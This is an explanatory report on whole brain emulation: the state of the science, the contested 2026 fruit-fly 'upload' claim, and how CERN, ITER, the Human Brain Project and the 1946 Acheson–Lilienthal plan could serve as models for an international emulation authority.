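# An international authority to develop whole brain emulation

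## What brain emulation is and what a joint project would own

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying the working structure of a particular brain into software, so that the software behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human, a mouse or a fruit fly, although headlines in March 2026 suggested that a fruit fly had been emulated. Many neuroscientists want it for the insight it would give into perception, memory and decision-making. Clinicians see a way to try out treatments quickly, and some researchers see a route to AI systems whose architecture resembles our own. A working human emulation would also put a mind, or something that behaves very much like one, into a file that its owner could start, stop and duplicate. Such a file would be an odd thing to own and possibly a powerful one, so several states might want to develop and hold the technology together. This report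 calls the hypothetical body that would do so an emulation authority. What it would own depends on how emulation works and how far the science has advanced.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition of brain emulation, which distinguishes it from simulation, goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from the University of Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts it. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation produces the same outputs as its target, by whatever internal means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics as the target, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail.

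In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on a person's diary. The model may learn the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none. By this standard, much of what people loosely call "uploading" would not count as emulation.

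Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "some chosen level" should be. Modelling neurons and synapses (the contacts between neurons) might be enough, or a faithful copy might also need hormones, glial cells or the particular proteins at each synapse. Only experiments can settle this, and nobody has yet done so even for a worm. Under the 2025 report's definition, a "whole" brain emulation must include at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons. A working model of one part, such as the visual cortex, is a partial emulation, and a joint project would probably own many of those before it owned a complete one.

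### Recording, mapping and running

The work begins with recording a living animal's neurons while it perceives and acts, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that brighten when a cell is active. Researchers need the recordings to set the model's parameters and to check the finished model against the animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at the resolution of single cells. The nearest attempts reach about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. In mice the figure is about a million cells, roughly 1 percent of the brain. In human patients, surgeons can insert a probe that records around a hundred neurons for ten or twenty minutes, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe complete human coverage as permanently out of reach. So anyone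 who wants to emulate a human will have to infer how the neurons behave from what they look like, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Brains are mapped after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neuron connects to which. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

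Complete maps of the nervous system exist for the worm (around ten) and the fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest fly map, which covers a male's brain and nerve cord. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls this the largest brain map to date. As of the 2025 report, teams had imaged whole zebrafish larvae but were still correcting the tracing. The largest dense map of mouse tissue covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample was about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

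At $100 a neuron, a crude estimate puts the cost at $7 billion for the mouse's 70 million neurons and $8.6 trillion for the human's 86 billion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, which raises the cost, though better software lowers it. Images of one mouse brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Those of a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much, although the best compression methods might shrink either by a factor of up to 128.

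Then someone has to run the model. A single graphics processor can now run a model of an insect-scale nervous system. At human scale, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Because there is no human wiring map, they estimated the connections from ordinary brain imaging, so the run tested the hardware and did not emulate any particular person's brain. In November 2026 a Stanford initiative set out to build another "digital twin" of the human brain, a model that will learn from data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model that learns to reproduce recorded activity has the same limitation as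 the diary model unless its inner workings also match the brain's.

### The fly of March 2026

On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced the "first multi-behaviour brain upload", and a day later it posted that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In the accompanying video a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. The announcement dates come from *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

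Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the announcement. The virtual fly's brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from an earlier map of the fly brain. Shiu is also on the Eon team and is a co-author of the 2025 report. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants because nobody has measured them cell by cell. Some evidence supported the model before Eon used it. When Shiu's group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions, but not all.

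Eon's engineers joined this brain to a published model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, their program passes touch and taste signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body, and sends the result to controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons would affect movements such as turning. A separate model supplied the visual activity, which the engineers call somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The engineers also write that the result does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behavior.

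Critics objected to the role of the controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that if the controllers can already make the body walk, output from a random number generator could pass for fly behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants the model's internal activity compared with a living fly's, and some sign that an "upload" carries an individual's memories. Neuroscientists at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx*. They attached the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly, trained the networks that joined the two, and got the fly's body to walk.

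The worm-fly result needs some care, because the worm-fly learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn a reward, whereas Eon set its main links by hand. The paper's reviewers also noted that worm circuits produce rhythms of their own, which may have helped, and asked for a control run with random wiring. Still, the experiment shows that a convincing walk is weak evidence about the brain model behind it. Eon showed that a brain model built from a real wiring map can run in a loop with a body and trigger suitable routines at suitable moments. It did not show that the model's internal activity matches that of any fly, which the definition of emulation requires. The company nonetheless plans a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would mean extending the map from one cubic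 millimetre of mouse brain tissue to the whole brain.

### How large a human emulation would be

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that, if Moore's law held, there would be enough computing power to emulate a human brain at the level of spiking neurons by 2019, and with a finer model of each cell's electrical behaviour by 2033. The 2019 estimate was somewhat optimistic, given how slowly the 14,012 processors ran. Forecasters who built on the roadmap also tended to count only processing power, because they expected there to be enough storage years sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips.

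Their own estimate for the mouse is that each neuron needs 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, which comes to 1 or 2 terabytes of memory for the whole brain. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would require between 26 and 340 quadrillion operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A current top-end graphics processor holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. These figures assume very simple neurons. If the proteins turn out to matter, the requirements will be higher, and nobody can say by how much.

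### The assets

An emulation authority could own six kinds of thing. The ratings below are inferences from present techniques, and some of them could change.

| Asset | Is it scarce? | Can others copy it? | Can an owner hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines | Yes, at the scale a human brain needs | Only by building more | Not easily |
| Raw scans | Yes | Yes, but the volume makes it slow and costly | In part; the storage is bulky |
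| Methods for turning scans into models | Yes; none yet works for a whole mammal | Yes, as code and papers | Yes |
| Templates | None exists | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| Computers | Less so; they have many other uses | Others can buy them | Yes, inside an ordinary data centre |
| Trained staff | Yes | Only through years of training | Not easily |

A template is the stored emulation of one scanned person, from which running copies start. It differs from the scan behind it mainly in size. On the figures above, a human template would take up a petabyte or two, about a millionth of the size of the raw images, and would fit on something like a hundred hard disks. It would be much easier to remove from the site than the scans, and the time needed to copy it would matter a good deal if a host government seized the site. How much detail an emulation needs is unsettled, and the answer affects security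 because a template that included every protein would be much harder to move.

Scanning machines seem like the natural thing for states to own jointly. At current speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues envision plants the size of semiconductor factories, or whole synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays) dedicated to scanning brains. Inspectors could find a plant like that, but its size depends on the scanning technique. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until light microscopes can make out synapses, and teams have already used a version of it to image entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, though at lower resolution. If the higher-resolution versions become as fast, a scanning site might become much smaller and easier to miss.

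Most of this field shares its methods and data freely. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* notes that a map of a complete fly nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, is free online. The male map followed in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* suggests that programmers had it "playing" the video game Doom almost at once. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most contained no full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. Still, people with no laboratory were building on the map within eleven days of its publication. By contrast, Eon made its claim in March without a paper, a preprint or a code repository, so outsiders had trouble testing it. If an authority also kept its methods secret,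 the people best able to tell whether it had really emulated a brain would be unable to check.

The last of the six assets is the staff. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Staff may be the scarcest of the six assets for now, and they can resign. A template of one skilled researcher would relieve the shortage, because its owner could start as many copies as the computers allowed. Much of the strategic advantage people expect from emulation depends on this.

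So fences and inspectors would mainly protect the scanning plant, which matters most before the first good human scan. After that scan, control depends on a file small enough to steal, methods that anyone can copy once they leak, and a few hundred people. Should a company, one government, or several governments together be in charge of these?

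## How CERN, ITER and the Human Brain Project share ownership

Governments have run laboratories jointly since the 1950s, usually because a machine cost more than any of them wanted to spend alone. Three of these projects are useful models for an emulation authority. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best known. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, has China, Russia and the United States among its members, and an emulation authority would probably want all three countries to join. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013, set out to simulate a human brain. The three projects differ in who owns the equipment, how members pay, who picks the director and who may use the results.

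### CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954 and took its present form in 1971. It limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The same article bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The publication rule reinforces the ban on military work, because a state seeking a military advantage would gain little from results its rivals could also read, and the other members would probably notice research that was never published.

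The CERN convention fairly clearly implies that CERN owns its accelerators, though it does not say so outright. CERN has legal personality in every member state, and it builds and runs the machines. If the members dissolve it, the state where it has its seat handles the liquidation, and the members divide any surplus in proportion to what each has paid in since joining. A member therefore has something like a shareholder's claim on the surplus, rather than a claim on specific equipment.

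CERN's member states pay according to their national income. The CERN Council, on which every member sits, sets the scale of contributions every three years, based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. The Council may cap any one member's share of a programme and may lower the contributions of poorer countries. States pay only towards the programmes they take part in. A state that joins later also owes a special contribution towards what the others have already spent on equipment, which reduces the earlier members' contributions.

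The formula suits states of roughly similar size. If an emulation authority copied it and admitted the United States and China, those two members would provide a large part of its money, but each would have one vote on the Council, like every other member. The cap would limit their contributions, but others would have to make up the difference.

The Council can also appoint or dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all the members, so no single government can impose or block a director. The Director-General attends the Council's meetings but has no vote.

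Two lesser-known clauses of CERN's convention matter for emulation. The first requires members to help with the exchange of people and scientific information, but lets any state withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security. The second requires CERN to try not to duplicate work already under way in its members' national laboratories. The convention also allows members to build their own accelerators. This is the opposite of exclusive ownership, under which only the international body may lawfully carry out an activity.

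### ITER

ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They signed its founding agreement in Paris in November 2006 (text accompanying European Commission, *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006). The ITER Organization can own property in its own name, and Euratom, as host, provides the land for free. The agreement initially runs for 35 years. After the last experiments, the organisation hands the plant to France, along with a fund for dismantling it, and France remains bound by the agreement's rules on peaceful use. A worn-out, radioactive reactor is a burden, so the other members give up little by leaving it to France. Under the same clause in a treaty on brain emulation, the host government could receive the scanning plant and every template stored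 there.

ITER's members pay partly in money and partly in kind, by supplying components, services and seconded staff. Each member delivers its share through its own legal body, called a Domestic Agency. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, contributes almost half of the project, according to Genova24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples* describes the other six members as sharing the rest of the construction cost equally, which comes to about 9 percent each.

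The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which the fusion reactions will take place, is an example of this. It will weigh about 5,200 tonnes. South Korea made four of its nine sectors and Europe made the other five. The work took 16 years and involved at least 15 European companies. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the last sector reached the site this autumn.

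Payment in kind lets governments spend the money at home and leaves them with factories and engineers able to make reactor parts. Fusion for Energy's director, Marc Lachaise, told Genova24 that the European sector has reached a point where knowledge and skills are decisive in the "race" to fusion. The members are building one machine together, but each is also preparing to compete in the industry that may follow. A similar emulation authority might have one member build the microscopes and another write the software that traces neurons. Each would gain skills it could use in a rival project, although a state that had made only one part would need years to learn to make the others.

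ITER is very late. Under the current schedule, which dates from 2024, research with hydrogen and deuterium starts in 2034, the magnets reach full energy in 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that ITER ultimately needs, starts in 2039. The 2039 date is four years later than in the 2016 plan, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion and says the project has slipped about 18 years since its first timetable.

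Some of the lost time went on repairs. Tests in late 2021 revealed a leak in the vessel's thermal shield, which engineers traced to cracks in the cooling pipes, and crews had to lift out an installed module. Workers also spent three years correcting the edges where the vessel's sectors meet. But in July 2026 the sixth of nine modules went in almost six months ahead of schedule, and the last should follow in about a year, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

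ITER's total cost is hard to state because the members credit one another for components at values agreed beforehand, while each pays its own manufacturers whatever the parts actually cost. Finding the true total would require adding up seven sets of accounts. An emulation authority that accepted payment in kind would have the same problem, and its members could easily disagree about who had paid a fair share.

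An annex to the ITER agreement covers inventions made during the project. When a company or institute working for one member invents something, the inventor or the member may own it. But the member must give the other six members and the ITER Organization an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. The other members are also entitled to a licence for commercial fusion, which the owner may charge for, on terms no worse than it offers outsiders. Inventions by the ITER Organization's staff belong to the Organization, which licenses them to every member on much the same terms. All these licences remain in force if a member withdraws.

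A state that pays 9 percent of ITER's construction cost gets research rights to everything the project invents, which explains much of ITER's appeal to its smaller contributors. Trade secrets that a supplier already had are an exception. ITER may use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but the supplier's home member only has to make its "best efforts" to sell the other members a licence or the finished part.

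The Council unanimously chooses the Director-General for a five-year term, renewable once. Members promise to use what they get from ITER only for peaceful purposes. The promise does not cover technology they develop independently, and no member has to hand over anything if doing so would breach its own export controls.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project had no treaty and no member states. It and a project on graphene won a competition in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, offered about €1 billion each to two "flagship" research projects. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, a jury of 25 experts picked it from six finalists, and the Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision. At least one juror was a neuroscientist.

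The project's director was Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In 2009 he had told an audience that a simulation of the whole human brain was possible within ten years. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes the central aim as a simulation with tens of trillions of synaptic connections. Markram's team planned to model the brain's components and let larger-scale behaviour emerge from them. This approach is closer to emulation than training a program to imitate behaviour is. But the target was the human brain in general, so even complete success would not have produced a template of any particular person.

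*Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) explains that only about €430 million of the project's headline budget was Commission money for the core team. Most of the rest depended on scientists around Europe, who would have to win grants from national agencies or private funds and then persuade the project's managers to accept them. The project had no large central machine for the partners to own jointly. Few partners seemed to know of a plan for a private, Swiss-operated foundation to exploit any commercially useful results.

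In July 2014 Richard Frackowiak, one of the Human Brain Project's directors, called it "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent, who had joined the project early on, rejected the comparison. They pointed out that CERN grew up around large shared instruments that collect data to test carefully constructed hypotheses, and that the Human Brain Project had neither the instruments nor the hypotheses. Supporters preferred to compare it with the Human Genome Project, which biologists had also attacked at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical problems.

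These objections apply somewhat less to an emulation authority. Its scanning plant would be a large shared instrument, and a complete wiring map of one brain is about as clear a goal as a complete genome. The objections still apply to the later, unsolved step of turning the map into a working model.

The crisis came when the project's leaders dropped the cognitive neuroscience programme, which studies how brains produce thought and behaviour, and its 18 laboratories from their plan for the second phase. On 7 July 2014 a group of neuroscientists published *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (Abeles, Aertsen and colleagues, 2014). They criticised the project's poor governance and narrow science, and asked the Commission to move the money to ordinary research grants if its review could not fix these problems. Failing that, they would refuse to apply for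 partnering projects. The letter had 154 signatures on the first day and more than 750 by September.

The threat was serious because about half of the budget was supposed to come through the signatories. Emulation researchers would have even more leverage, because their field is so small that a boycott by a few dozen of them could halt an emulation authority.

In October 2014 the project's board agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre, according to the project's slides in FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders 17 Septembre 2015* (2015). The mediation committee reported in March 2015, and all but two of its 27 scientists sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board of directors and so decided how to divide the money among 112 institutions. Some of it went to projects run by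 Markram and other board members. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards, to which he reported.

The mediators judged the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*. They wanted its leaders to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). But they supported the project's work on databases and software for neuroscience.

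Reform had started before the report appeared. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the board voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reports that a governing board of 22 members took its place, although Zachary Mainen, who had helped organise the open letter, was unsure what difference it would make in practice. The new management also told every group, including Markram's, to reapply for its funding every two years. National agencies were reluctant to become partners, which added to the project's money troubles, according to Research Professional News.

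Bad governance does not fully explain the failure to simulate a brain. Better managers would still have lacked a human wiring map and a method for turning one into a working model. But weak oversight probably let the project go on promising a simulation for longer than it should have. Andreas Herz, one of the mediators, put most of the blame on how the EU makes decisions, because officials had wanted a spectacular project that would help European industry catch up.

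The American BRAIN Initiative, announced in April 2013, met similar doubts. Its organisers paused while a panel of 15 scientists spent a year in public workshops working out what the programme should do, and research teams then competed for grants. An emulation authority could use the same method while nobody knows which approach will work, but this would be much harder once the authority had something to keep secret.

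### EBRAINS and the looser networks

According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the Human Brain Project never simulated a whole human brain and changed direction several times. But it left behind EBRAINS, a digital infrastructure through which neuroscientists share data, tools and methods. The project's leaders had already begun to describe their work as infrastructure in *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues), whose subtitle refers to a research infrastructure to "decode" the brain. So the nearest thing to a multinational emulation project ended up providing shared services that are useful to anyone working on emulation, in Europe or elsewhere.

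Other cross-border efforts share even less property. The International Brain Initiative coordinates national and regional brain-research programmes, which keep their own budgets and laboratories. SYNAPSE, a consortium of synchrotron laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, divides the work of imaging brains with X-rays among its members' existing machines. SYNAPSE is a more interesting model for an emulation authority, because synchrotrons are one candidate for scanning a whole human brain. Because the machines are in several countries, no government could seize them all by sending police to one site. But each country keeps its own synchrotron, so a member that left would take its machine with it.

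### Results that members can safely share

The members of CERN, ITER and the brain consortia pool money or equipment and intend to share the results. The founders did not design these projects to hold a technology that one member could use to dominate the rest. University libraries already have CERN's papers, so a state that left with copies of them would gain no advantage. A lead in fusion could be worth a great deal of money, so ITER's members agreed to license inventions to one another and left each member free to run a national programme.

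The treaties let members withhold sensitive material, through a security exception at CERN and an export-control exception at ITER. Both bodies can work with these exceptions because particle physics and a prototype reactor do not depend on members' military secrets. In an emulation project, the main product would itself be sensitive. If members could withhold whatever seemed important to their security, they might withhold the methods that make emulation work, and the authority would own little beyond equipment such as microscopes.

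Copying the rules on results would be riskier still. A duty to publish like CERN's would require the authority to release a template of a skilled researcher to everyone, including states that had refused to join. Licences like ITER's would confine the template to members, but each member would have a permanent right to use it, even after leaving. An authority with neither rule would have to work largely in secret, which would make its plans harder for outsiders to challenge. Neuroscientists were able to challenge the Human Brain Project because they knew enough about its plans to object.

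A joint project does not necessarily discourage rivals. Frégnac and Laurent thought that the impression of an exceptional European investment in the Human Brain Project had spurred the United States and China to start well-funded programmes of their own. The evidence for this is thin. President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative only three months after the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as a flagship, and planning probably began before that. Still, no rule of CERN, ITER or the Human Brain Project would have hindered a rival.

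These problems matter much less in the early stages of emulation. A body like CERN could map animal brains, build better microscopes and test models of flies and mice in the open. The difficulty would come at the first good human scan, when members would have to stop publishing some results and decide who could use them. Changing the CERN convention or the ITER agreement takes the consent of every member, and by then at least one government might prefer the old rules. The founders of an emulation authority would therefore need to write the switch from open to restricted results into the original treaty, years before anyone knew what a working emulation could do.

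## The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

In early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a small group of Americans proposed sharing control of it through an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have owned the world's uranium and every plant able to make bomb material. Governments never set it up, but the argument for it is still the main precedent for giving an international body exclusive ownership of a dangerous technology.

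In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study controls, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, chaired the group. Three others were executives at Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author according to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021). The consultants worked for seven weeks and visited the bomb plants and laboratories. They offered the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,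 1946), as "a place to begin". Most people call it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

Under most early proposals, governments would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they didn't. The consultants started from the same idea but gave it up, partly because peaceful atomic energy and bombs require mostly the same steps. A reactor that supplies heat to a power station can also make plutonium for a bomb. If a treaty allows the reactor and forbids the bomb, the reactor itself breaks no rule, and an inspector has to work out what the government intends to do with the plutonium. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to detect an operation that is banned outright than to detect an unlawful purpose behind a lawful one.

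The practical difficulties were also large. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters, they would have to keep track of where scientists, engineers and probably students were working. Factory owners would have to show foreigners some of their trade secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Governments might bribe or threaten the inspectors. An inspector who had never heard of a new way to enrich uranium would not recognise a factory that used it.

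The consultants worried most about rivalry between governments. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and if every country had lawful plants, every government would have grounds to suspect the others. The consultants still considered inspection vital, but they looked for a system with much less to inspect.

Inspectors would face the same difficulty with brain emulation. A laboratory scanning brains to study dementia would need much the same microscopes and software as one making a template of a weapons designer.

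### Dangerous and safe activities

The plan depended on uranium being the only reasonably abundant natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only in special conditions, so an authority could hope to find and control them. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

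The Acheson–Lilienthal report called an activity dangerous if it solved, either as it stood or after small changes, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the explosive isotope of uranium), and making a weapon from that. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though ore needs a lot of processing before it can be used in a weapon.

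| Activity | Who could carry it on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
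| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | No use in making weapons |
| Running small research reactors | States and private bodies, under licence | Too little material for a bomb |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and private bodies, under licence and some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few weapons would take two or three years |

The consultants opposed giving the authority a complete monopoly. Such a monopoly would be "hard to live under", according to the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and the irritation might in time erode support for the plan. It would also cut the authority's experts off from scientists elsewhere. The authority would still control a great deal under the consultants' plan. Licensed power reactors would need fuel from the authority's own reactors, which would generate about a kilowatt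 for every kilowatt the licensed ones produced, so roughly half of all nuclear power would be an international monopoly.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced. They wanted the authority's charter to name the clear cases and provide a way to reclassify the others, but they did not settle who would decide. Some changes might need the consent of every government, and others only a decision by the Security Council or the authority's own managers. A treaty on emulation would need a similar clause, which would be harder to write because nobody knows how much detail a working emulation requires. A microscope suitable only for mouse brains might become dangerous if someone showed that a coarser scan was enough to emulate a human brain.

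### The danger signal

Under the plan, only the authority could mine uranium. Any other mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal," wrote Barnard and colleagues, who called such a mine a "red light". A reactor or enrichment plant that a government built for itself would also be a violation, as would any interference with the authority's plants.

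The warning had to come early enough for other governments to act on it, a requirement specialists now call timely warning. The consultants thought it would, because a state might hide one plant but could not hide all the large and unusual facilities that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would need. Nuclear Policy 101 says a small research reactor could safely stay in national hands because it might need ten years or more to yield enough plutonium for one bomb. A government that already had the separated plutonium could fit it into a weapon within days or hours.

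When applied to emulation, the argument works well for scanning plants the size of semiconductor factories but badly for templates. If a government broke the rules by running a stolen template in an ordinary data centre, outsiders would see little sign of it. After the first good human scan, emulation would require no scarce material like uranium for an authority to control.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the consultants left that to other governments. Nuclear Policy 101 takes this to mean that enforcement relied on those governments' willingness to go to war. To give them time to respond, the consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries so as to keep a strategic balance. They estimated that a government that seized some of the plants would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to matter in a war.

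### Why the authority would do research

The consultants wanted the authority to build reactors, search for ore and do research as well as carry out inspections. They thought a body that only inspected would attract the sort of man who had once joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. The wider work could offer careers in a growing field, as the airlines did, and they hoped it would draw able people from many countries.

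Research would also help the authority to see when the line had to move. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous and used a lot of power, but no law of nature required this. If someone found a way to enrich uranium in a small building, the authority needed to know first. The consultants even wanted it to study atomic explosives, because they thought a ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone ignorant of what was possible. They also did not want to leave the subject to rival governments.

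The authority's staff would do much of their inspecting in the course of other work. An engineer who came to advise on a power reactor would learn more about it than a policeman could, and the operators would have some reason to welcome the visit. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let the staff in.

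This part of the plan would probably carry over to emulation quite well, at least while the field is small. The world has fewer than 500 specialists, so an authority that employed a good share of them would tend to hear of new methods early.

### What the authority would own and what it would license

The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would own the reactors that made plutonium, the enrichment and separation plants, and all the stockpiles. By-products such as radium and vanadium would be sold on the ordinary market. The plutonium reactors would also generate a lot of electricity, which the authority could hand over at the plant for the host country to distribute.

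States or their citizens would own safe reactors under licence. The authority would approve each design and might insist, for example, that a power reactor have no place where operators could insert uranium to breed plutonium. It would lease the fuel to the reactors' owners but still own it, and the lease would give its staff the right to visit. The consultants expected the authority to deal with governments and leave each government to deal with its own companies. They suggested that countries could bid for these power plants, so that a country short of coal and hydropower would offer more.

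Leasing works for reactor fuel because the authority can weigh what comes back, but a borrower could return a template file and keep a copy. An emulation authority would therefore have to run the emulations on its own computers and give members only the results.

### Denaturing

Licensing power reactors made sense only if their fuel was hard to turn into bombs. To make it hard, the consultants relied on denaturing, which means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for weapons but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes because they have the same chemical properties. In uranium fuel, the denaturing isotope is uranium-238. In plutonium, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242 give off heat and stray neutrons, and the neutrons can start the chain reaction too soon and ruin the explosion.

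Barnard and colleagues claimed that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant, which would take complex plants and considerable skill. They doubted that anyone could design a bomb that used the material with the denaturant still in it, and were certain that doing so would take a very large effort. Security rules prevented them from giving technical details. Time called their brief statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, because the plan proposed to distribute the supposedly harmless material freely.

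Twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, qualified the report's claims about denaturing on 9 April 1946, twelve days after it was published. Their statement appeared in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped write the original report. The twelve estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a plant to remove the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had such a plant. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but would not prevent it. The scientists added that the report had never proposed to rely on denaturing alone, and they still expected denaturing to help.

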